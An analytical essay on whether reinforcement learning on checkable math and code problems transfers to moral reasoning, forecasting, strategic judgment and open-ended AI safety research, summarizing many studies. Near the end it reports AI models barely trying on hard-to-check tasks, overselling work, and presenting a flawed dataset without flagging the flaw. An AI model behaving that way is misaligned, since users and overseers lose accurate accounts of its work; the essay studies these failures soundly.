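Chiu and colleagues graded 14 reasoning models on moral dilemmas and compared their scores with those on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, a broad academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, and Chatbot Arena, which measures what users prefer. The correlations ranged from -0.245 to 0.216. The models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing moral considerations against each other logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its strength in mathematics and programming competitions, met 27% of the criteria about logical weighing. In a dilemma about chess coaching, it did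 not mention that students who rely too much on an AI tutor may play worse in tournaments, whereas GPT-5 mini did.

Fourteen models are too few to establish that mathematical skill does not carry over, although this result appears to directly contradict the idea that it does. By a standard calculation, an observed correlation of 0.216 among 14 models is compatible with a true correlation between about -0.36 and 0.67. The upper end is almost as high as the typical correlation that Epoch found between tests of different kinds. The 14 models were also all recent reasoning models. Epoch warns that tests are more likely to rank models differently when the models come from a narrow period, because the sample then lacks pairs of very old and very new models, which almost any test ranks in the same order.

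Another problem is that the researchers graded the models' private reasoning instead of their final answers. For closed models such as OpenAI's, outsiders usually see only a summary of that reasoning, which may leave out considerations the model took into account. The two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is public, scored highest for identifying relevant considerations, at 69%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 32%. If much of the variation came from how companies display reasoning, it would hide any relationship between these scores and mathematics.

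Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also calculated a score corrected for length. They multiplied each model's score by 1,000 and divided the result by the average length of its reasoning in characters. A model that scored 60 with an average of 4,000 characters would get 15, while one that scored 50 with an average of 2,000 would get 25.

Without the correction, the smallest model scored highest in three of the five families that came in several sizes, but with it the largest scored highest in four. Neither version of the score was related to mathematics or coding results, which supports the researchers' position. But scores for private reasoning were only moderately correlated with scores for final answers, at 0.47 with the correction and 0.21 without it. MoReBench is therefore good evidence that models strong in mathematics don't always write thorough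 moral reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether they give good moral advice.

### Why correlation cannot identify the cause

Suppose that a model's conceptual score *C* depends on the quality of its base model *B* and on the amount of RLVR it received, *R*:

$$C = aB + bR$$

The question of transfer is whether *b* is greater than zero. If companies increase both ingredients together, so that *R* is always *k* times *B*, the equation becomes

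$$C = (a + bk)B$$

Test scores then determine only the sum *a* + *bk*, not *a* and *b* separately. For example, suppose *B* and *R* both take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four successive releases, and the models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics. The conceptual scores will be 10, 20, 30 and 40 whether all the gains come from the base model (*a* = 10, *b* = 0) or from RLVR (*a* = 0, *b* = 10). In both cases, they correlate perfectly with the mathematics scores.

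Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove some of the shared trend. But a company that can afford more RLVR than its rivals can usually also afford a better base model and better data, so all three would still tend to vary together. Researchers can estimate *b* properly only if they change the amount of RLVR and hold everything else fixed, as in the controlled experiments on small models.

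Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar uncertainty about benchmarks as a whole. It reports that a single common factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and offers two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one.

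A smaller second factor slightly favors the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. GPT-5 is at the opposite end of this factor. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both among the best judges on LMCA in 2025, so doing well on LMCA does not seem to require particular strength in advanced mathematics.

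Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, to see whether scores on it still track general capability. LMCA comes close, since its expert ratings are not public, and in 2025 its scores did track general capability. This favors the deep explanation, although many of LMCA's positions come from books and blogs that models may have read, and outsiders don't know how much philosophical argument companies include in training. But even if the deep explanation is right, larger base models could be improving the underlying ability, with RLVR mostly adding skill at problems that have answers.

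## Do the gains reach strategic judgment about AI risk?

AI systems now forecast many short-term events about as well as skilled people, but AI agents still make poor decisions about which research to pursue and when to give up on an idea. No published study appears to show how much training on mathematics and code has contributed to either result.

Some strategic questions about AI risk eventually get an answer. For example, anyone will be able to look up in 2028 whether the United States licensed large AI models by the end of 2027. Other questions, such as whether a research agenda is sound, may not get an answer in time to be useful.

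### Training on how events turned out

A forecast is a checkable task with a long delay, so companies can train models on questions that have already resolved. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a date before it closed and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability *p* and received the reward

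$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A model earns the most on average by reporting the probability it really expects.

Standard GRPO undermines this incentive. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the rewards are -0.01 and 0, so the 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are -0.81 and -1, so the 100% forecast scores 0.19 lower. The 90% forecast does better on average, because one loss of 0.19 outweighs nine gains of 0.01. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns both gaps into advantages of 1 and -1. The 100% forecast then gets the advantage of 1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

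Turtel and Franklin's team saw this happen. After standard GRPO without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When the team stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%. Their best results came from another algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, about 100,000 extra machine-generated questions, and combining seven forecasts per question. The table shows scores on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For example, if events that a model rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, the error is 0.10.

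| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after this training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training closed about 39% of the gap between the model and the market. Some of this gain may reflect better caution rather than better insight into events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), another project of this kind, gives an example of a model that is still wrong after training but has learned to hedge. A simple formula can also make finished forecasts more cautious. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that this adjustment improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is more than half of the 0.025 that the 14-billion-parameter model gained,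 though the questions were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes one such correction, applied outside the model, that beat forecasting-specific training. It calls for comparisons that use the same data, model and computing power.

Better caution probably can't explain all of the gains, though. In simulated trading against Polymarket prices, the trained model's bets returned more than 10%. Almost all the profit came from the most uncertain questions, those priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, its bets succeeded 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, so its forecasts seem to have contained information that the prices didn't reflect.

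Later projects have extended the method. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and let it beat a Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was also trained to search for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The saving is impressive, but a difference of 0.002 on so few questions is weak evidence that the small model forecasts better, and on the usual scale both models did slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

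### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

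In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the result, but its main objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, although they normally work in teams and update their predictions. The institute has to extrapolate from those predictions to today's questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026.

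AI systems may also do well on ForecastBench by copying market prices. The benchmark shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the forecasters with enough resolved questions clearly beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so this part of the benchmark can't establish that people have an advantage.

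Results from other comparisons are mixed. Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four margins was not statistically significant. Those bots used models that are now more than a year old. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price. With search, the six leading models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on an index based on the Brier score. Without search, every model did worse than the market.

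AI systems therefore seem to be about as accurate as market prices on short-term questions with plenty of public information. That would already help a safety team trying to predict when a rival company might release a model. But many important questions about AI risk have no market price, and someone has to think of them before anyone can forecast them. Strategic judgment also includes deciding that who can steal the model matters more than when it is released, which ForecastBench doesn't test.

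### Did mathematics and code help?

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether training on mathematics or code improves forecasting. Cheng and colleagues included no forecasting test in their 2026 comparison of models before and after RL on mathematics. Turtel and Franklin's team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They didn't report how well the Qwen model forecast before that training, or whether it would have improved as much from training on events.

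The forecasting records of finished models don't settle whether RLVR improves forecasting. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not build as a reasoning model, led the models on ForecastBench in October 2025, but its forecasts closely matched market prices, so its lead is only weak evidence against RLVR. The July 2026 leaders are only weak evidence for RLVR because they combine recent models with many other components. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and collects forecasts from several models before another model produces a final answer. Metaculus estimates that a good system of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

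RLVR may improve accuracy while making a model's probabilities less reliable. A mathematics checker gives full marks to a correct answer whether the model was certain or guessing, and treats all wrong answers alike. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such rewards can worsen calibration even as accuracy rises. In *System1-Arena* (2026), allowing four openly available models to reason for longer made all of them more accurate but didn't always improve their Brier scores. Those results cover 13 subjects, only one of which is forecasting.

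*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a more extreme case from a test on 300 prediction-market questions. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was about as accurate as the other models but had the worst calibration. Its Brier score was about 80% worse than if it had given every event the average chance of 40%. The test compared different companies' models instead of one model with more and less reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning caused the overconfidence.

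### Research without a score to follow

Choosing and running a research project involves many decisions that can never be checked against an outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents used inside AI companies in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. METR based this broad assessment on company information, benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, not on a controlled comparison of the two kinds of work.

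Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at research judgment more closely. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a new kind of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

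The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own. But they scored the two finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and argued that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents regularly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They had time to start again, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

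Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, but bias is unlikely to explain the rejections because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents had days for questions on which the authors had spent months, but they left more than half of their model budget unused, and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number.

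### The same model with a score to follow

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at research when it had a measurable score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build agents that train other models to behave better. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests, all of which already had public benchmarks. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, testing them in training runs of about 30 minutes, and sharing the results.

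Each agent tried to close the gap between a model's original score on a benchmark and a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.90 would close 75% of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximized the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a weakness in one test.

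For all ten problems, the top method also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. This is not a fair contest between human and AI judgment, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

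The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they didn't lack promising ideas for this work. But people had made the most strategic decisions in advance, choosing which failures mattered and which tests would count as evidence of a fix. Those choices affected the outcome, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents would have no target to work toward if a new kind of failure had no benchmark.

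### Missing ability, missing effort or poor grading

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks lack of effort is part of the problem. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that models "seem to barely try at all" on very hard-to-check tasks, especially conceptual and writing tasks. He is describing his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he often gives models unusually difficult work.

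One of his examples shows how a model can have an ability without using it. He asked models to build a dataset of questions that required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, a model presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem, though it immediately identified the flaw once he asked whether there were any issues. A model trying to produce a useful dataset would probably have pointed out the flaw unprompted.

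Anthropic views its models' behavior more favorably. In a report Greenblatt quotes, the company calls a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned yet on almost every dimension it can measure. Greenblatt replies that such measurements may miss long, difficult tasks like his. The disagreement is mostly about whether models behave honestly and follow instructions, so it doesn't directly settle whether they try hard at conceptual work.

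Kirgis and colleagues' results partly support Greenblatt and partly count against him. The unused budgets look like a lack of effort, and earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse literature reviews and writing. But the agents didn't try to make weak results look impressive. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no significant cheating.

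When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but still ran inadequate experiments and contributed nothing new. This suggests that the agents lacked some ability as well as effort, but the researchers disagree about which ability. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to revise their early conclusions.

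Poor grading could cause both problems, because training can encourage careful work only if the grader can tell it from careless work. Suppose careful work raises a model's chance of producing a good research plan from 40% to 70%. A perfect grader that passes only good plans would raise the model's average reward by 0.30. A grader that judges plans correctly only 60% of the time would pass 48% of the careless plans and 54% of the careful ones, so the reward would rise by only 0.06. If the extra work also lowered the reward by 0.10, for instance through a penalty for long answers, careless work would earn more and training would encourage it. Greenblatt likewise suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training is the main reason models oversell their work, though he thinks their lack of effort has partly separate causes.

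Unreliable grading also makes the gap harder to measure. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes important tasks on which people and AI agents could miss the same errors. An agent's research plan might therefore look sound to every available reviewer and still be wrong. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had flaws that experts could recognize, so their rejection is little evidence of how often experts would catch subtler mistakes.

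Forecasting offers a way to grade some of this judgment. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict whether a safety method will work before anyone tests it, and which new failures will appear in the next generation of models. Experiments and later models would eventually show whether the predictions were right. But a safety team would learn the results only for the methods it chose to test, so a model that wrongly advised against a promising method might never lose any reward for the mistake.

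## Why would reasoning skill carry over, and why might it not?

Training on mathematics and code could improve reasoning about AI risk if it teaches general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking each step and abandoning an approach that fails. A model trained on logic puzzles used such habits on olympiad mathematics, but it had learned them mainly by imitating another model, and reinforcement learning (RL) then made some of them much rarer.

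Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. If RL mostly improves reliability, training on mathematics can't make a model much better at philosophy than its base model was at its best.

### From logic puzzles to olympiad mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had never been through RL. They trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. In one puzzle, Bridges, the solver connects islands so that each has the right number of bridges.

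The model solved none of the test puzzles at first, so RL would have had almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with SFT on correct solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then trained two copies of the resulting model with RL, one with a standard reward and one with a bonus for unusual solutions. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems each version solved. OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 very difficult problems.

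| Version | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| SFT, then standard RL | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| SFT, then RL with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 |

The starting model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the puzzles couldn't have added any, so they must have changed how the model used what it had learned. On AIME 2025, however, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced 17.6 of the 20.2 points gained by the version with standard RL. On the hardest problems, standard RL barely changed the model's accuracy on a single attempt. The model with standard RL solved six more problems within 32 attempts, but some of that difference could be luck.

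### Which habits carried over

To see what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split the model's reasoning into short passages and used a classifier to label each as one of nine types of step, such as planning, computing, checking, proposing a tentative claim, or backtracking after rejecting an approach.

Before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on puzzles, the model's answers to OlymMATH-Hard contained 0.1 checks on average and almost no tentative claims or backtracking. Afterward, the average answer contained 4.0 checks, 2.0 tentative claims and 0.4 instances of backtracking. The model learned these habits from puzzle solutions and used them on math problems, which is good evidence that reasoning habits can transfer.

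Standard RL strengthened only some reasoning behaviors. The model computed and checked more often, and the longest unbroken run of such steps in an answer rose from an average of 3.2 to 6.6. But tentative claims fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The researchers suggest that once the model could usually recognize the right approach to its training puzzles, exploring alternatives rarely earned extra reward. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is more likely to be wrong.

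The bonus for unusual solutions was meant to correct this by giving extra reward to correct solutions that the SFT version was unlikely to produce. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, and tentative claims recovered to about 60% of theirs. This version solved 16 problems that the standard RL version did not. On those problems, the sequences of moves that the researchers associate with recovering from a bad start appeared in 3 of 24 successful answers and 8 of 488 failed ones. The rate among successful answers was about eight times the rate among failed ones, but this comparison rests on only three successful answers, and the other 21 did not contain these sequences.

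Mathematics may also be unusually easy to improve by training on something else, as the Guru experiments suggested. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter base model gained about 20 points on MATH500 after training on any one of four subjects, including puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with coding. The mathematical gains from puzzles may therefore be better evidence that models have a lot of unused mathematical skill than that habits learned from puzzles are useful everywhere.

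### What a checker doesn't reward

Puzzles and mathematics problems often give clear signs that an approach has failed, while conceptual questions give much weaker ones. In the puzzle Bridges, for example, a solver who guesses wrong will eventually find an island with no room for the bridges it needs, and the solver can check a finished grid against the rules.

A model can reason without error and still give a useless answer if it starts from the wrong concept. Suppose a user asks whether advanced AI systems will have goals, because they want to know whether such a system might resist being switched off. The model could define a goal as any state that a system tends to bring about, then correctly test several kinds of system against that definition. But even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, so the answer wouldn't help the user. Checking the steps wouldn't reveal the problem, because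 they are consistent with each other. The model would also have to check whether its definition suited the question.

The problems used in RLVR also nearly always have answers. A model would get no reward for replying that a question is confused, so training discourages that reply even though it is sometimes the best one in philosophy. This fits the results from SOOHAK, where more time helped models solve hard mathematics problems but not recognize flawed ones. Background judgment is also hard to reward. Someone thinking about an AI treaty has to decide how relevant the history of nuclear arms control is, and no final answer shows whether they weighed it correctly.

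Despite these differences, some skill may transfer to conceptual work, because philosophical arguments also contain checkable steps. A careful check might have caught Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia, when it confused reporting a belief with endorsing it. It is reasonable to expect RLVR to help more with finding faults in arguments than with choosing concepts, but nobody seems to have tested this by tracking a model's reasoning moves on philosophical or strategic questions before and after RLVR.

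Even in arithmetic, a model may get more answers right without getting better at representing mistakes internally. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RL. They planted errors in its solutions to school arithmetic problems and trained simple classifiers to detect those errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, while the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The evidence is limited because the improvement was small and the first stage they examined came after 200 training steps, when some of the change may already have happened.

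### Does RL add ability or make it more reliable?

The dispute over what RL adds relies on a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test. After RL, it has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest.

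| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt. But the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and solves almost every problem within 100, while the trained model can never solve more than 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL-trained models did better when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes models find solutions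 more efficiently but doesn't teach them fundamentally new ways to reason. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its base model could not.

The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. This part of the evidence is thin because the test used only two problems.

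Yue and colleagues checked whether base models succeed by guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. They read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, since an answer there must pass a set of tests.

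### The reply from prolonged training

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which claims that prolonged RL expands the boundaries of a model's reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, summarizes the argument this way: RL looks limited only in subjects the base model already knows well, and can add a lot in others. The ProRL team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and modified GRPO to keep the model exploring. Among other changes, they periodically reset the reference copy that the model is penalized for drifting from.

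Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared two ProRL models with the model they started from. They gave the models up to thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's claim about less familiar subjects.

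Results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the other model scored 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had 30% and the other model had 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On one of these, BoxNet, Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics raised the share of questions Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

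Some comparisons at very large numbers of attempts mean little. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, but random guessing among the thousand possible answers would solve nearly all of the problems in that many attempts.

### How RL can add abilities and lose others

A model's coverage, meaning the share of problems it can solve given many attempts, can fall even while it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most RL updates can't raise pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance per attempt is 1/8, which already puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can only make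 the model more reliable at it, and may make the model lose the ability to solve others.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, its average accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, but a rule that scores each wrong answer -1 can still make the model less likely to repeat the answers it has tried.

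Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They found that hard problems do the most to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in subjects the base model knows well. The model has less to forget in unfamiliar subjects, which would explain why ProRL did better outside mathematics.

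The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL raised pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained base model, but mostly improved reliability when SFT came first. The paper suggests that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had less left to discover during RL.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a strict sense the base model can always produce the right answer, and RL only makes that answer more likely. But if RL raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten, the ability is new for anyone using the model. At one in a million, 1,024 attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing even one right answer.

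*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how RL changed small models trained to play chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

RL still needs some initial successes to reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested small models on artificial tasks that required combining several simple skills. Some models performed every skill reliably but did not improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills was enough for RL to start working. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found that models with almost no initial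 chance of producing the desired behavior failed to learn it from rewards for success alone.

### How much philosophy a base model contains

If RL mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, transfer to conceptual questions depends on how much good conceptual reasoning the pretraining text contained. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at predicting human chess games before RL played better after it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL helped most when pretraining had included some difficult material but not enough for the model to master it. In that case, RL raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points.

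Pretraining text includes a lot of philosophy but probably much less careful argument about AI risk, which is a young subject. It also includes many bad arguments and some bad mathematics. During RL on mathematics, a checker can separate good solutions from bad ones, but this training doesn't evaluate philosophical arguments. It would favor good philosophical arguments only if they depended on the same habits as correct mathematical solutions, and it could just as well favor arguments that only look methodical.

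*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that asking a model the same question many times and picking the best answer can work only if the model gives good answers enough probability to begin with. Extra attempts are useless if no correct answer is within the model's reach (*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, 2026). Even when a good answer is among the samples, a person or an automated system has to recognize it.

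Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a question about AI risk are good. A batch of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one good answer, and a perfect checker could find it. But suppose the only available judge approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. On average, it will approve 4 of the 5 good answers and 19 of the 95 bad ones, so only about 17% of the answers it approves will be good. Choosing the most common answer would probably fail too, since most of the answers are bad.

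For open-ended safety questions, a model's accuracy on its first attempt matters more than its pass@100. In mathematics, RLVR is best at raising first-attempt accuracy. If that improvement carried over to conceptual work, RLVR could be very valuable there even without adding new abilities.

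## Can training on checkable problems make open-ended thinking worse?

RLVR can make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know something, and one group of researchers has observed this change between training stages. The evidence that RLVR makes a model produce fewer ideas is weaker, because SFT and preference training seem to cause most of that reduction.

Both worries appear in *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay from August 2026. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The essay hypothesizes that heavy RLVR erodes the abilities a model needs for philosophy and strategy, so a checkpoint from before RLVR might do this work better than the finished model. If so, the essay calls for AI companies to develop that checkpoint properly and give safety researchers access to it. The essay builds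 on the writer Wei Dai's view that AI may be worst at philosophy.

The author lists three possible harms. A model may produce fewer distinct ideas when asked the same question many times. It may stop admitting uncertainty. Its writing may also get worse in ways that are hard to notice, with compressed, jargon-filled sentences that sound precise but aren't.

These are conjectures, and the author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on open-ended work after different amounts of each kind of training. The author also grants that open-ended research involves keeping a long argument coherent and checking its steps, skills that models probably learned from training on checkable problems.

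### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. An ordinary checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If the checker also subtracted 1 for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

In general, if a wrong answer costs *c*, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth making only if

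$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, any guess that has some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

GRPO trains models out of saying "I don't know." If one answer in a group is a lucky guess, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers, so the model becomes less likely to say it.

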